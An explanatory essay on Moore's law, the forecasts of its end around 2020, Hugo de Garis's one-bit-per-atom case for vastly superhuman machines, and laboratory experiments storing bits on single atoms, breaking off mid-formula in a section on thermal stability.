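# Moore's law, the forecasts of its end around 2020, and the hardware for machine intelligence

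## Moore's law and the forecasts that it would end around 2020

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, put the interval at one year. In 1975 he revised it to two years. Chip companies used the doubling as a timetable for planning their factories and products, and kept fairly close to it for about half a century, though nothing in physics requires it.

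Components cannot shrink for ever, and from about 2000 a number of engineers, executives and physicists expected Moore's law to end around 2020. That date also mattered to forecasters of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected memory to reach one bit per atom by then and inferred that machines would far surpass the human brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used hardware growth to estimate when computers would match the brain. The accuracy of such forecasts depends first on which quantity the forecasters assumed would keep doubling.

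### Transistors, chips and process nodes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon (the channel) from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain), and the voltage on a third terminal (the gate) turns the current on or off. On and off represent 1 and 0. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. In his 2017 essay *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares making a chip to printing. Machines project patterns of light onto a silicon wafer while gases deposit material on it or etch material away, and the whole circuit forms at once, like the letters on a printed page. A circuit with more components therefore takes no longer to make, provided that enough of the copies work. Engineers call the share that works the yield.

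Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres, or about 190 per square millimetre, according to *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Tim Cross's 2016 survey for The Economist. McKenzie (2023) reports in Physics World that by 2019 Intel could fit more than 100 million transistors into one square millimetre.

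A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing. Engineers used to name each node after a length on the chip, first in microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and later in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Kahng (2002) listed the industry's nodes as 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32, 22 and 16 nanometres. Each length is about 0.7 times the one before, so each step roughly halves the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and doubles the density. The names no longer match the lengths. McKenzie calls the node name "essentially a marketing term" and notes that neighbouring gates on a "2 nanometre" chip are about 50 nanometres apart.

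### What Moore predicted

Moore's original claim was about the cost of components as well as their number. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) began with the cost of making one component, which could be a resistor, diode or capacitor as well as a transistor. Adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the price of the silicon and packaging. Past a certain point the yield falls, and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number of components that minimized this cost at about 50 in 1965. He observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, the chip with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components by 1975.

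Moore had little evidence for his forecast. His graph started from a single transistor in 1959, and Brooks counts only four real circuits after it, from 1962 to 1965. Doubling one component every year for sixteen years gives 65,536, the number Moore forecast.

The forecast still turned out well. *Better, Cheaper Chips*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times article, reports nine doublings in the ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the growth since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area and finer lines had raised density about 32 times, which together explain a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in circuits and devices, mainly layouts that left less of the silicon idle. But the densest memory chip of 1975 already had almost no idle space, so Moore expected cleverness to add at most another factor of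 four. With only larger chips and finer lines left to drive growth, he expected it to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Over twenty years, the gap between the two rates grows very large. The table applies each rate to a chip with 65,000 components. It also includes the popular 18-month version, which Moore, in an interview with Engineer Live, traced to his Intel colleague Dave House. House's version concerned computing power, but it is often mistakenly applied to component counts.

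| Doubling interval | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years | 65,000 components after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024 times | about 1,050,000 times | about 68 billion |
| 18 months | about 102 times | about 10,300 times | about 670 million |
| 2 years | 32 times | 1,024 times | about 67 million |

Events matched the bottom row of the table. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) expected a memory chip of 64 million bits, with roughly one transistor per bit, to go on sale that year or the next. However, the slowdown began in 1975, about five years earlier than he had forecast. He had expected it later because he knew Intel was preparing denser memory chips, and by his own account he would have forecast better with less inside information. Those chips turned out to be especially sensitive to alpha particles from packaging materials, which could erase stored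 bits, and Intel never sold them as memories.

### Four quantities under one name

Moore remarked that by 1995 the term "Moore's law" had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. People who ask whether the law has ended usually have one of four quantities in mind: transistor density, the cost of a transistor, the speed of a processor, or the amount of computing a dollar buys.

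Density is the measure closest to Moore's own count of components per chip, but it is narrower, because the count also rises when chips get bigger. By Intel's figures, the transistor count doubled about every two years between the 4004 and a 2014 server chip with over 5 billion transistors, while density doubled about every two and a half years between the 4004 and 2019. The cost of a transistor depends on both density and the price of processing a wafer. If a new node doubles both, each transistor costs as much as before.

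Processor speed usually means the clock rate, the number of times per second that the transistors can switch in step. Cross reports that clock rates have barely changed since the mid-2000s, because shrinking transistors stopped saving energy. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only when a programmer can divide the task among them.

Computing per dollar, or price-performance, is the number of arithmetic operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Designers can raise it without changing the transistor, by arranging transistors better for a particular job. Brooks objects to a well-known chart of this quantity, which the investor Steve Jurvetson had updated from earlier work by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The chart's earlier points are general-purpose computers, but its last points are graphics processors, chips that carry out many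 simple additions and multiplications at once. Brooks calls the substitution "a bit of a sleight of hand". He is right if the goal is to run ordinary programs faster, but his objection is weaker if the goal is to estimate how large a neural network a given budget can run, since such networks consist largely of the operations that graphics processors do well.

For decades the distinction hardly mattered, because shrinking the transistor improved density, cost and speed together. Moore described this in 1995 as an exception to Murphy's law. Twenty years later the industry was setting a separate target for each. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in which chipmakers jointly forecast their own technology, asked of each new node, every two to three years:

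- at least 30% more clock speed at the same energy;
- at least 50% less energy per switching operation;
- at least 50% less area;
- 35 to 40% less cost for a chip shrunk to the new node.

The chapter adds that smaller dimensions had once been enough to bring such gains and no longer were.

In 2016, whether Moore's law was over therefore depended on which of four measures was used. Clock speed had stalled a decade earlier. On cost, the analyst Linley Gwennap told Cross that "from an economic standpoint, Moore's law is over". Density was still rising, though more slowly, and computing per dollar was also rising, with help from specialised chips. When McKenzie wrote in 2023 that "we are certainly not yet done with Moore's law", he meant density, so he did not contradict Gwennap, who was talking about cost.

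### The dated forecasts

People have asked about a physical limit for as long as the law has existed. The physicist Carver Mead recalled in a *Q&A* that Moore once asked him whether electron tunnelling, in which electrons pass through thin barriers that ought to stop them, would limit how small a transistor could be. Mead said it certainly would. In 1975 Moore named the charge of the electron and the atomic structure of matter as the fundamental limits, and judged that the industry was still far from both.

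By 2000, two scientists at Hewlett-Packard had worked out how many electrons would have to move on or off the gate to switch a transistor if shrinking continued on schedule. They estimated about 1,000 at the time of writing, eight by 2010 and fewer than one by 2020. Since a fraction of an electron cannot switch a transistor, the trend had to break before 2020. They expected trouble soon after 2010, when there would be so few electrons that chance variation would blur the difference between a 0 and a 1. The forecast assumed a particular rate of shrinking, and a slower rate would make these dates later.

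Moore's own later estimates also rested on physics. In April 2005, in *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*, he gave the industry "another 10 to 20 years before we reach a fundamental limit", or until 2015 to 2025, citing the size of atoms. He expected progress to continue after that, because engineers could still make larger chips with billions of transistors. In a September 2007 interview, which Fortt (2007) covered for Fortune in *Live*, he estimated 10 to 15 years, or 2017 to 2022. The 2005 Los Angeles Times article also reported estimates of an end around 2020. According to Fox News (2015), the physicist Michio Kaku predicted "the collapse of Moore's Law" in about ten years around the time Intel launched its 22-nanometre processors in 2012, arguing that standard silicon technology could not sustain exponential growth.

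The most influential forecast came from the industry's own roadmap, whose 2015 edition appeared in the summer of 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) summarised the forecast for a wide public, saying that after 2021 it would no longer be economical to make silicon transistors smaller. The forecast was narrower than the headline suggests, because the measure that stopped falling in the roadmap's chart was gate length, at about 10 nanometres. The trade site SemiWiki pointed out that shorter gates remained possible but would cost too much. The roadmap also did not predict that density would stop rising. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that manufacturers would probably keep raising density by stacking transistors in layers, and HPCwire noted that the roadmap expected stacking to become the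 more economical option by about 2020.

The industry may not have held this view firmly. As Semiconductor Digest observed, the roadmap's 2013 edition had still shown the gate length falling, so the forecast of a halt had emerged within two years. In the successor roadmap, IRDS (2022), published a year after the supposed halt, the industry's planners expected devices to "continue to aggressively scale" for another five years and aimed to move logic chips to three dimensions in 2025.

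### False alarms and the atomic floor

Earlier forecasts of the end had a poor record. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview for Scientific American, Moore told Gibbs that engineers had once commonly thought one micron was the smallest feature light could print. In *The first 40 years of Moore's Law*, a 2005 interview, he recalled expecting a limit at one micron himself, and then at a quarter of a micron. By then the industry was working below a tenth of a micron. In 1995 he could see no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18 microns. Economic warnings had a similar history. Moore also told Gibbs that people had once dreaded the first billion-dollar factory. The Hewlett-Packard scientists extended the trend in factory costs and projected that a single plant would cost $30 billion to $50 billion by 2010. Cross put the cost of a leading plant at about $7 billion in 2016, and McKenzie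 gives $33 billion for one due to open in 2025.

Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked to Cross that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. The serious argument behind the joke is that if informed people, including Moore, have predicted a limit several times and engineers have passed it each time, the next prediction deserves less confidence than its technical detail suggests.

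How far the failure of earlier forecasts counts against the 2020 ones depends on why they failed. The one-micron limit was wrong because forecasters treated the wavelength of the light and the lens as fixed, and engineers replaced both. The formula behind the limit remained correct: the smallest feature a lens can project is about 0.61 times the wavelength, divided by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it gathers. Early machines used blue light of 436 nanometres and an aperture of 0.16, which gives 1.7 microns. Ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 0.93 give 0.13 microns.

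Atoms limit how small digital circuits can get, which Brooks explains with a pile of sand. A circuit only has to tell yes from no, as a person can tell whether there is a pile on a table. Half the pile works as well, and so does half of that, until only a single grain remains, which can't be halved. He puts the equivalent limit for circuits at about 5 nanometres, or some 20 silicon atoms, because quantum effects begin to dominate below that width.

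His figures also give rough dates for when features would shrink to the scale of atoms. The features of the 4004 were 10 microns wide, or about 40,000 silicon atoms. Each doubling of density divides lengths by 1.41, so it takes 22 doublings to reach a width of 20 atoms and about 31 to reach a single atom. At two years per doubling, starting in 1971, features would reach those widths in about 2015 and 2032. This is why so many physical forecasts cluster around 2020, when the two-year trend would bring features close to the size of atoms.

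The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a node's name gives the size of the transistor. If gates on a "2 nanometre" chip are 50 nanometres apart, about 200 atoms separate them, and in 2017 there was much more room left for shrinking than Brooks thought. The limit also applies only to shrinking transistors within a flat layer, and stacking them avoids it. Past false alarms are therefore strong evidence against forecasts that depend on one tool, such as a lens or a light source, but almost no evidence against the claim that shrinking within a flat layer must end. They are still a good reason to distrust any particular year given for that end.

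Despite that record, warnings about chips are not always premature. Clock speeds did stop rising. Marc Snir, a supercomputing expert at Argonne National Laboratory, told Cross that the industry's roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade, with promised innovations arriving years late or not at all.

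## Why one bit per atom was expected by 2020

Most of the dated forecasts concerned the width of a transistor's parts. Other forecasters counted the atoms in the structure that stores one bit, and extended the falling count until it reached one. Physicists working on quantum computing cited this forecast because it gave their subject a deadline. De Garis went further and used it to argue that machines could one day exceed the human brain trillions of times over.

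### Keyes's curve

The atom count comes from Robert Keyes, an IBM researcher, who in 1988 plotted the number of atoms that held one bit against the year. Prashant's *A Study on the basics of Quantum Computing* describes this number as falling exponentially since 1950. An exponential fall is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so a reader can extend the line to the year when one atom would hold one bit.

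Several introductions to quantum computing reach similar dates by extending Moore's law. *Basics of Quantum Computation* assumes that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year and gives 2017 for one bit per atom. *Quantum gates and decoherence* gives the same year, and *Information and Computation* gives about 2020. *Quantum computing* also gives 2020, but for components "at the atomic scale", which could be several atoms wide. In June 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen asked an internet mailing list what might extend Moore's law beyond 2020, "when we hit atomic-sized components". Sandberg (1998) replied that anything smaller would need engineering at the density of atomic nuclei, and that this might be a real limit because such matter is so unstable.

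The agreement among these texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all extend the same trend. They also use the date only as a reason to study quantum mechanics in computers, and that reason would be almost as strong if the date were wrong by twenty years.

A related curve shows the number of impurity atoms in one transistor. Chipmakers add small numbers of these foreign atoms to silicon to control how it conducts. Lo (2008), in *Why Quantum Information Processing*, notes that the number per transistor has also fallen exponentially and would reach about one by 2020 "or so". The transistor would then work with a single electron, so Lo concludes, like the Hewlett-Packard scientists he cites, that the trend cannot continue past 2020.

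Writers have sometimes confused the two curves. Prashant reprints a plot from Keyes's 1988 survey and describes it as showing the electrons needed to store one bit, but according to its caption, it shows impurities in transistors used for logic. The difference matters because impurities are rare. If one atom in 5,000 is an impurity, a region with a single impurity still contains 5,000 atoms, and that number must halve about 12 more times to reach one.

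The number of impurities also falls more slowly than the number of silicon atoms as transistors shrink. *The Future of Solid-State Electronics* (Keyes, 1992) gives the rule for the thin insulating layers inside a transistor: w² = 2εV/(Ne), where w is a layer's thickness, ε measures how the material responds to an electric field, V is the voltage across the layer, N is the concentration of impurities and e is the electron's charge. Engineers could not lower the voltage as fast as they shrank the parts. At a fixed voltage, halving the thickness requires four times the concentration of impurities. A region half as long in every direction has an eighth of the volume, so it holds an eighth as many silicon atoms but half as many impurities.

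### De Garis's argument

De Garis led a research group that built hardware for artificial neural networks. De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, predicted a major war late in the century over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines of godlike intelligence. His case that such machines were possible began with memory:

1. If Moore's law continues until about 2020, one atom can store one bit. An excited atom, in which an electron has more energy than usual, stands for 1, and an unexcited atom stands for 0.
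2. An object the size of an apple contains about 10²⁴ atoms, or a trillion trillion, and could therefore hold 10²⁴ bits.
3. Circuits that gave off no heat could fill a solid block instead of a flat chip, and the block could be as large as an asteroid, with about 10⁴⁰ atoms.
4. The human brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons. At 10¹² bits to simulate each one, a brain needs 10²² bits.
5. The asteroid could therefore hold 10⁴⁰ ÷ 10²² = 10¹⁸ brains, or a million trillion.

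De Garis added that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so an artilect could do the work of a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds. Multiplying 10¹⁸ brains by that speedup gives 10²⁴, the scale of his claim that artilects could be "trillions of trillions" of times above the human level.

The arithmetic is correct, and some of his assumptions are conservative. His allowance for one brain works out to ten million bits for each of the quadrillion connections between neurons that he mentions elsewhere in the book. A ball of 10⁴⁰ silicon atoms would be about 7 kilometres across, whereas the asteroids he imagined were hundreds of kilometres across.

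But Moore's law accounts for little of this result. By the same figures, an apple-sized memory with one bit per atom would store 100 brains. The remaining factor of 10¹⁶ comes from using an asteroid instead of an apple, and the trend in chip density is no evidence that anyone could build a computer that large.

### How many doublings remained

The 2020 date depends on the area that one bit occupied when de Garis wrote, the area of an atom, and the time each doubling takes. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, written at about the same time as his book, put the density of bits in a computer at roughly one per square micrometre, or one million square nanometres for each bit. Semiconductor Digest's *Ed's Threads* (2014) puts silicon atoms about 0.3 nanometres apart, so each takes up about 0.09 square nanometres of a flat surface. A bit therefore occupied about 11 million times the area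 of an atom, and reaching one bit per atom would take about 23.4 doublings of density.

| Doubling interval | Time for 23.4 doublings | One bit per surface atom, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 years | 2023 |
| 18 months | 35 years | 2035 |
| 2 years | 47 years | 2047 |
| 2.5 years | 59 years | 2059 |

The starting density is a rough figure, but the result does not depend on it much. If the best memory chips of 2000 packed bits ten times more tightly, about 20 doublings remained before one bit per atom. That point would come in 2020 at one doubling a year, or in 2040 at one every two years. By Brooks's figures, a line would be one atom wide in about 2032. This is earlier than the table's 2047 because a memory cell is several lines wide.

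De Garis's date therefore requires a doubling every year, the rate that Moore gave up in 1975. De Garis wrote that capacities doubled "every year or two", which spreads the possible arrival dates over more than two decades. The longer record favours a doubling about every two years. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* compares the density when it was written, one bit per square micrometre, with one bit per square centimetre fifty years earlier. That is a 100-million-fold increase, or one doubling every 1.9 years.

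The yearly rate also explains the 2017 date. *Information and Computation* writes Moore's original curve as 2^(t − 1962) transistors per square inch, where t is the calendar year. A square inch of silicon has room for about 7 × 10¹⁵ surface atoms, and the curve reaches that number around 2015. However, it gives 270 billion transistors per square inch for 2000, more than 400 times the density of one bit per square micrometre. The curve had been far too high for years when physicists extended it to 2017. *Information and Computation* reports that the doubling time had lengthened to 18 to 24 months, yet still gives about 2020 for one bit per atom.

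De Garis usually forecast that one atom would hold one bit by 2020 if Moore's law lasted until then. At one doubling every two years, this would have been wrong even if the law had held, because the ten doublings from 2000 to 2020 would still have left each bit covering about 11,000 surface atoms. He also dropped the condition when he answered a reader's letter, writing, "We will have 'one bit per atom' computer memories within 20 years."

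Later figures show that 2020 was much too early. According to Semiconductor Digest, a six-transistor memory cell made at the 22-nanometre node covered at least 100,000 square nanometres, the area of about 1.1 million atoms. Spiria's *One Bit, One Atom* (2017) put magnetic storage at about 100,000 atoms per bit. Reaching one atom per bit by 2020 would have taken between 16 and 17 halvings in three years. Science Friday's *Storing Digital Data With an 'Atomic Abacus'* (2016) and Spiria both reported that laboratories had stored a bit on a single atom, but no manufacturer sold such a memory.

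### Counting by area and by volume

Extrapolating an atom count can give an earlier date than extrapolating a transistor count, because a bit occupies a volume as well as an area. Keyes reported in 1992 that the smallest feature on a chip had halved in width every five years. The area of a component, and so the number of atoms on its surface, therefore fell by a factor of four in five years, which means it halved every 30 months. If the component's thickness shrank at the same rate, the number of atoms in its volume fell by a factor of eight in five years, halving every 20 months.

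The number of atoms in a volume falls faster than the number on its surface, but it also starts higher. In a cube these two effects cancel, and both counts reach one when the side is one atom long. Memory cells are usually much thinner than they are wide, so the volume count reaches one sooner. For example, a cell 1,000 nanometres wide and 30 nanometres thick, with atoms 0.3 nanometres apart, has about 11 million atoms on its surface. At Keyes's rate that number reaches one after 59 years. The cell's volume has about 1.1 billion atoms, and at the faster rate that number reaches one after 50 years.

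The earlier date is physically impossible, though, because after 50 years the cell would be about three atoms wide and a tenth of an atom thick. A count by volume reaches one atom early because, in the formula, the thickness keeps shrinking below the size of an atom.

### From a surface to a solid

Moore's law describes components on a flat surface, but de Garis's apple stores bits throughout its volume. A cube of silicon 3 centimetres on a side, with atoms 0.3 nanometres apart, contains 10²⁴ atoms in 100 million layers. At one bit per atom, one layer would hold 10¹⁶ bits, or one millionth of a brain by his measure. Going from one layer to 100 million would take between 26 and 27 further doublings, more than the 23.4 that separated the chips of 2000 from one bit per surface atom.

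De Garis knew he was assuming solid circuits and said that engineers did not yet build them because of heat. He expected reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, to remove the heat. To place 10²⁴ atoms correctly, he relied on molecular machines and on structures that assemble themselves as an embryo does. He thought molecular engineering would probably be well established by about 2020, since many scientists thought so.

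His count also leaves no atoms for anything except storage. A usable memory needs wires to find each bit and circuits to read and change it. It must also keep each bit until it is needed, but an excited atom usually loses its extra energy within a tiny fraction of a second. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* agrees with de Garis that no law of physics forbids one bit per atom, and says that experimental quantum computers already stored information on single atoms and nuclei, mostly using the magnetic states of nuclei or closely related states of atoms. It also explains that ordinary computers spread each bit over many particles to make the bit more stable and easier to control, so the large number of atoms per bit is partly a safety margin.

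Keyes was also cautious about such limits, writing in 1992 that electronic information handling is "a technology rather than a science" and that elementary physics may not be enough to explain its limits. Cost matters as much, because a computer needs many millions of working components. A principle that works for one device in a laboratory may fail when a factory has to make a million nearly identical copies.

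### From storage to intelligence

Some of de Garis's colleagues accused him of assuming that enough memory and computing power would produce intelligence by themselves. He replied that human beings show that molecules can be assembled into intelligent, conscious creatures, and that science can copy nature's method. He admitted that neuroscience was still "painfully inadequate", but he expected molecular tools to reveal how neural circuits work and faster electronics to improve the resolution of brain scanners. He reported that some people thought scanners would be able to see individual connections between neurons by about 2020. Engineers could then copy a brain into a computer without first having a theory of intelligence.

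Human brains show that intelligent matter is possible, but not that the knowledge to build it will arrive at the same time as the memory. De Garis's own laboratory is evidence that the memory can arrive first. In 1993 he said he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 his machine could handle 75 million, which he fairly described as one order of magnitude short, but he had no working brain. His team evolved small networks by trial and error, which did not always develop as intended, or at all. He wrote that no theory existed to guide the work.

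His timetable for artificial brains varied. In one chapter he thought it highly likely that they would be cleaning homes and looking after children within 20 years, but in another he thought it would take at least 50 years "to even begin to make real achievements" in building them. He expected one-bit-per-atom memory by 2020 and artilects, his godlike machines, later in the century, so the failure of the 2020 date undermines his schedule for the hardware more than his belief that such machines are possible.

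The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this style of forecasting in general, without naming de Garis. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he argued that Moore's law had held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. They had never denied that it would run into physical limits. He wrote that believers in a coming technological singularity extend the law indefinitely and then apply its curve to nanotechnology, biology and the study of the mind, where no industry is working to such a plan.

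One of Nordmann's examples is communication between brains and computers. People could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006, and enthusiasts projected that the rate would match speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that each bit takes great concentration to send, and that removing this obstacle requires knowing far more about how thoughts relate to brain processes, which faster electronics do not reveal.

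Nordmann's objection applies well to de Garis's expectation that brain science would speed up along with chips. It applies less well to the claim about memory, where the exponential trend was real and de Garis mainly misjudged its rate. Nordmann also argued that technology had changed life less in his own time than in his grandmother's, but this has little bearing on either claim. A reader commenting on the article made a similar point, that a history of accelerating technology is only supporting evidence and what matters is whether people can assemble enough processing power to produce a self-improving AI.

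### The appeal to quantum computing

De Garis also appealed to quantum computing, which gave him his largest numbers. A register of N ordinary bits is in one of 2ᴺ possible states at any time, while a quantum register can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of all of them. De Garis reasoned that a quantum computer could therefore test every state at once, and that an asteroid with 10⁴⁰ quantum bits would gain a factor of 2 to the power 10⁴⁰. He wrote that "trillions of trillions of trillions" was too small by comparison. He acknowledged that the best quantum computers of the day had about seven quantum bits. In his view, science will usually find a way to build a machine if no theory rules it out, but even if that is true, it doesn't establish when the machine will be built.

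The claimed gain is also wrong for most problems. Reading a quantum register gives only one result, so an algorithm must make the right answer likely. Researchers know how to do this with a very large gain only for certain tasks, most famously factoring. Prashant estimates that ordinary computers using the best method of the 1990s would need 10²⁵ years to factor a 1,000-digit number, while a quantum computer would need a few million steps.

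Quantum computing offers a far smaller gain for searching through possibilities, which is closer to what de Garis had in mind. To find one item among M, an ordinary computer needs M/2 attempts on average, while Grover's quantum algorithm needs about the square root of M. For a 300-bit register, this reduces the work from about 10⁹⁰ steps to about 10⁴⁵, whereas de Garis expected a single test. Lo listed finding new tasks with a dramatic quantum advantage as the field's first major challenge, ahead of building a large machine.

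## Experiments that store a bit on one or a few atoms

Physicists stored a bit on a single atom well before 2020, when de Garis expected such memories. Some used the atom's position as the bit, and others used the direction of its magnetism. Almost all used a scanning tunnelling microscope.

### How a microscope reads and moves atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a fine metal tip about a nanometre or less above a conducting surface. A small voltage makes electrons tunnel across the gap. In *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface*, Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues write the resulting current as I₀ exp(−κz), where z is the width of the gap and κ is about 20 per nanometre. Widening the gap by a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom, therefore cuts the current to about a seventh. The tip scans the surface line by line, and a computer turns the signal into a map on which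 single atoms appear as bumps.

The same tip can also push an atom sideways, break its bond or pick it up if experimenters raise the voltage or move the tip closer. Don Eigler of IBM pioneered this in 1989 by moving xenon atoms on nickel, according to *Atomic-Level Computing* in Communications of the ACM. To read a magnetic atom, experimenters first pick up a few magnetic atoms on the end of the tip. The current then depends slightly on the direction of the magnetism of the atom below the tip.

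### Bits stored in an atom's position

In 2002 Bennewitz and colleagues stored bits at room temperature, using the presence or absence of a single silicon atom for each bit. They evaporated gold onto silicon, which formed parallel tracks five atom rows wide, with extra silicon atoms on top. Each bit occupied a cell of 20 surface atoms, because extra atoms any closer together influenced one another. To write a 0, they lowered the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope towards an extra atom for 30 milliseconds, and the atom stuck to the tip. To write a 1, they evaporated fresh silicon over the whole surface, which filled about 90% of the sites. They read 120 bits a second but judged the writing too slow and error-prone to be practical.

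Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, stored far more data. They covered copper with a square grid of chlorine atoms with gaps in it, and wrote data by moving the gaps. A pulse of current makes a chlorine atom hop into a neighbouring gap, so the gap moves the other way, as in a sliding puzzle. One gap and one chlorine atom side by side form a bit, and their order gives 0 or 1. More chlorine atoms separate the bits, so each bit takes up six sites on the grid.

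A computer program located the gaps in each image, planned their routes and steered the tip. The group used it to write 8,128 bits at 1.5 kelvin, just above absolute zero (room temperature is about 300 kelvin). The bits encoded a passage from a lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Reading a block of 64 bits took about one minute, and rewriting it took about two. At 77.5 kelvin, gaps the group had arranged stayed in place for 44 hours.

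Achal, Rashidi and colleagues (2018), in *Lithography for robust and editable atomic-scale silicon devices and memories*, stored bits on silicon covered by a single layer of hydrogen, where a missing hydrogen atom stands for 1 and a present one for 0. Voltage pulses of 20 milliseconds remove a chosen atom, and a jump in the current shows that the pulse worked. To put an atom back, the operator lowers a tip carrying hydrogen towards the bare silicon. Each bit takes up four sites. The group stored a simplified video-game tune in 192 bits by removing 62 atoms, which took 250 seconds.

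Erasing was slower, because the tip could replace only about three atoms before it needed more hydrogen. *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019) describes a method that avoids this limit. The experimenters prepare the unwanted bits and let hydrogen gas erase them. The gas took about 30 minutes to build up around the sample, and the erasures then happened within a minute of one another.

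### Bits stored in magnetism

Loth, Baumann and colleagues (2012), in *Bistability in Atomic-Scale Antiferromagnets*, looked for the smallest group of iron atoms that would behave as a reliable magnetic bit. They placed iron atoms in rows on copper nitride, where each atom's magnetism points the opposite way to its neighbour's. The two possible alternating patterns represent 0 and 1, and an electrical pulse from the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope switches between them in nanoseconds. Because the atoms' opposing magnetism cancels out, neighbouring bits barely disturb each other. DESY's *The world's smallest magnetic data storage* (2012), a release from a German research centre that took part, says the group packed bits one nanometre apart and fitted a byte into 96 atoms.

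Each bit had 12 atoms, in two rows of six. In smaller groups, the magnetism switched between its two patterns by quantum tunnelling, even without heat. The 12-atom bit worked up to about 5 kelvin. At about 0.5 kelvin, it flipped by itself less than once in 17 hours, according to Communications of the ACM.

Natterer, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Reading and Writing Single-Atom Magnets*, stored each bit on a single atom of holmium, a rare-earth metal. They put the atoms on a thin film of magnesium oxide at 1.2 kelvin. Below about 65 millivolts, the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope could read an atom without disturbing it. Each electron had only about a one in a billion chance of flipping the atom, so to write a bit they applied pulses above 150 millivolts until a reading showed the magnetic direction they wanted. They built two bits and set them to all four combinations. They could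 read both bits with a nearby iron atom, which absorbed radio waves at a frequency that shifted with the magnetic field of the holmium. Neither bit flipped by itself over several hours.

In *Force-Based Reading and Writing of Individual Single-Atom Magnets* (2025), Adachi, Ueda and colleagues read and wrote holmium atoms by force, to avoid the heat that a current produces. They worked at 4.5 kelvin in a strong magnetic field. The frequency of a vibrating cobalt-coated tip depends on the atom's magnetic direction, and moving the tip closer makes the atom flip. But the atom flips back and forth at random while the tip is close, so the operator has to withdraw the tip at the right moment. Pressing too hard pushes the atom to a neighbouring site, where it loses its magnetic memory, and it rarely returns.

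| Experiment | One bit | Bits written | Temperature | Retention | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennewitz and colleagues | 1 silicon atom in a cell of 20 | 4 in the published example | Room temperature | 2 to 3 years, calculated | 30 milliseconds per atom removed |
| Loth and colleagues | 12 iron atoms | 8 | Up to 5 K | Under one flip in 17 hours at 0.5 K | Nanosecond switching |
| Kalff and colleagues | 1 gap among 6 sites | 8,128 | 1.5 K | 44 hours at 77.5 K, observed | 64 bits in 2 minutes |
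| Natterer and colleagues | 1 holmium atom | 2 | 1.2 K | Several hours, observed | Repeated pulses |
| Achal and colleagues | 1 hydrogen atom among 4 sites | 192 | 4.5 K | 72 hours, observed | 192 bits in 250 seconds |

### A transistor with one atom at its centre

Fuechsle, Miwa and colleagues (2012), in *Realisation of a single-atom transistor in silicon*, made a switch instead of a memory. They stripped hydrogen from six neighbouring silicon atoms with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, then exposed the bare patch to phosphine, a gas whose molecules contain one phosphorus atom each. Brief heating to 350°C replaced one silicon atom with exactly one phosphorus atom. The method placed it to within one site of the crystal, or 0.38 nanometres. The group added a source, a drain and two gates in the same way, and buried the device under 180 nanometres of silicon.

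The gate voltage controlled the current through the atom, as in any transistor. An ordinary transistor conducts more as the gate voltage rises, but this one conducted only when the voltage lined up with one of the atom's energy levels, at about 0.45 and 0.82 volts. Between those voltages, the atom held a fixed number of electrons and blocked the current.

The device worked at about 0.05 kelvin and could not work at room temperature. Adding a second electron to the atom takes 0.047 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in moving across one volt). Thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.026 electronvolts, enough to blur the difference between blocking and conducting. The surrounding silicon also has to be very cold to insulate the parts from one another.

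Each gate of the single-atom transistor lay 54 nanometres from the atom, so the two gates were over 100 nanometres apart, about twice the distance between neighbouring gates on a commercial "2 nanometre" chip. In Physics World's *Researchers make single-atom transistor*, David Ferry of Arizona State University doubted that a device carrying one electron at a time could ever be fast enough for the electronics industry. Michelle Simmons, who led the project, called the transistor "a test of technology" and said its use to conventional industry was unknown. Her group wanted to use phosphorus atoms mainly as quantum bits.

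### Why a single atom loses its bit at room temperature

An energy barrier separates the two states of a stored bit. Heat keeps the atom jostling, and now and then a jolt carries it over the barrier and destroys the bit. The average time before this happens is

t = t₀ exp(E/kT),

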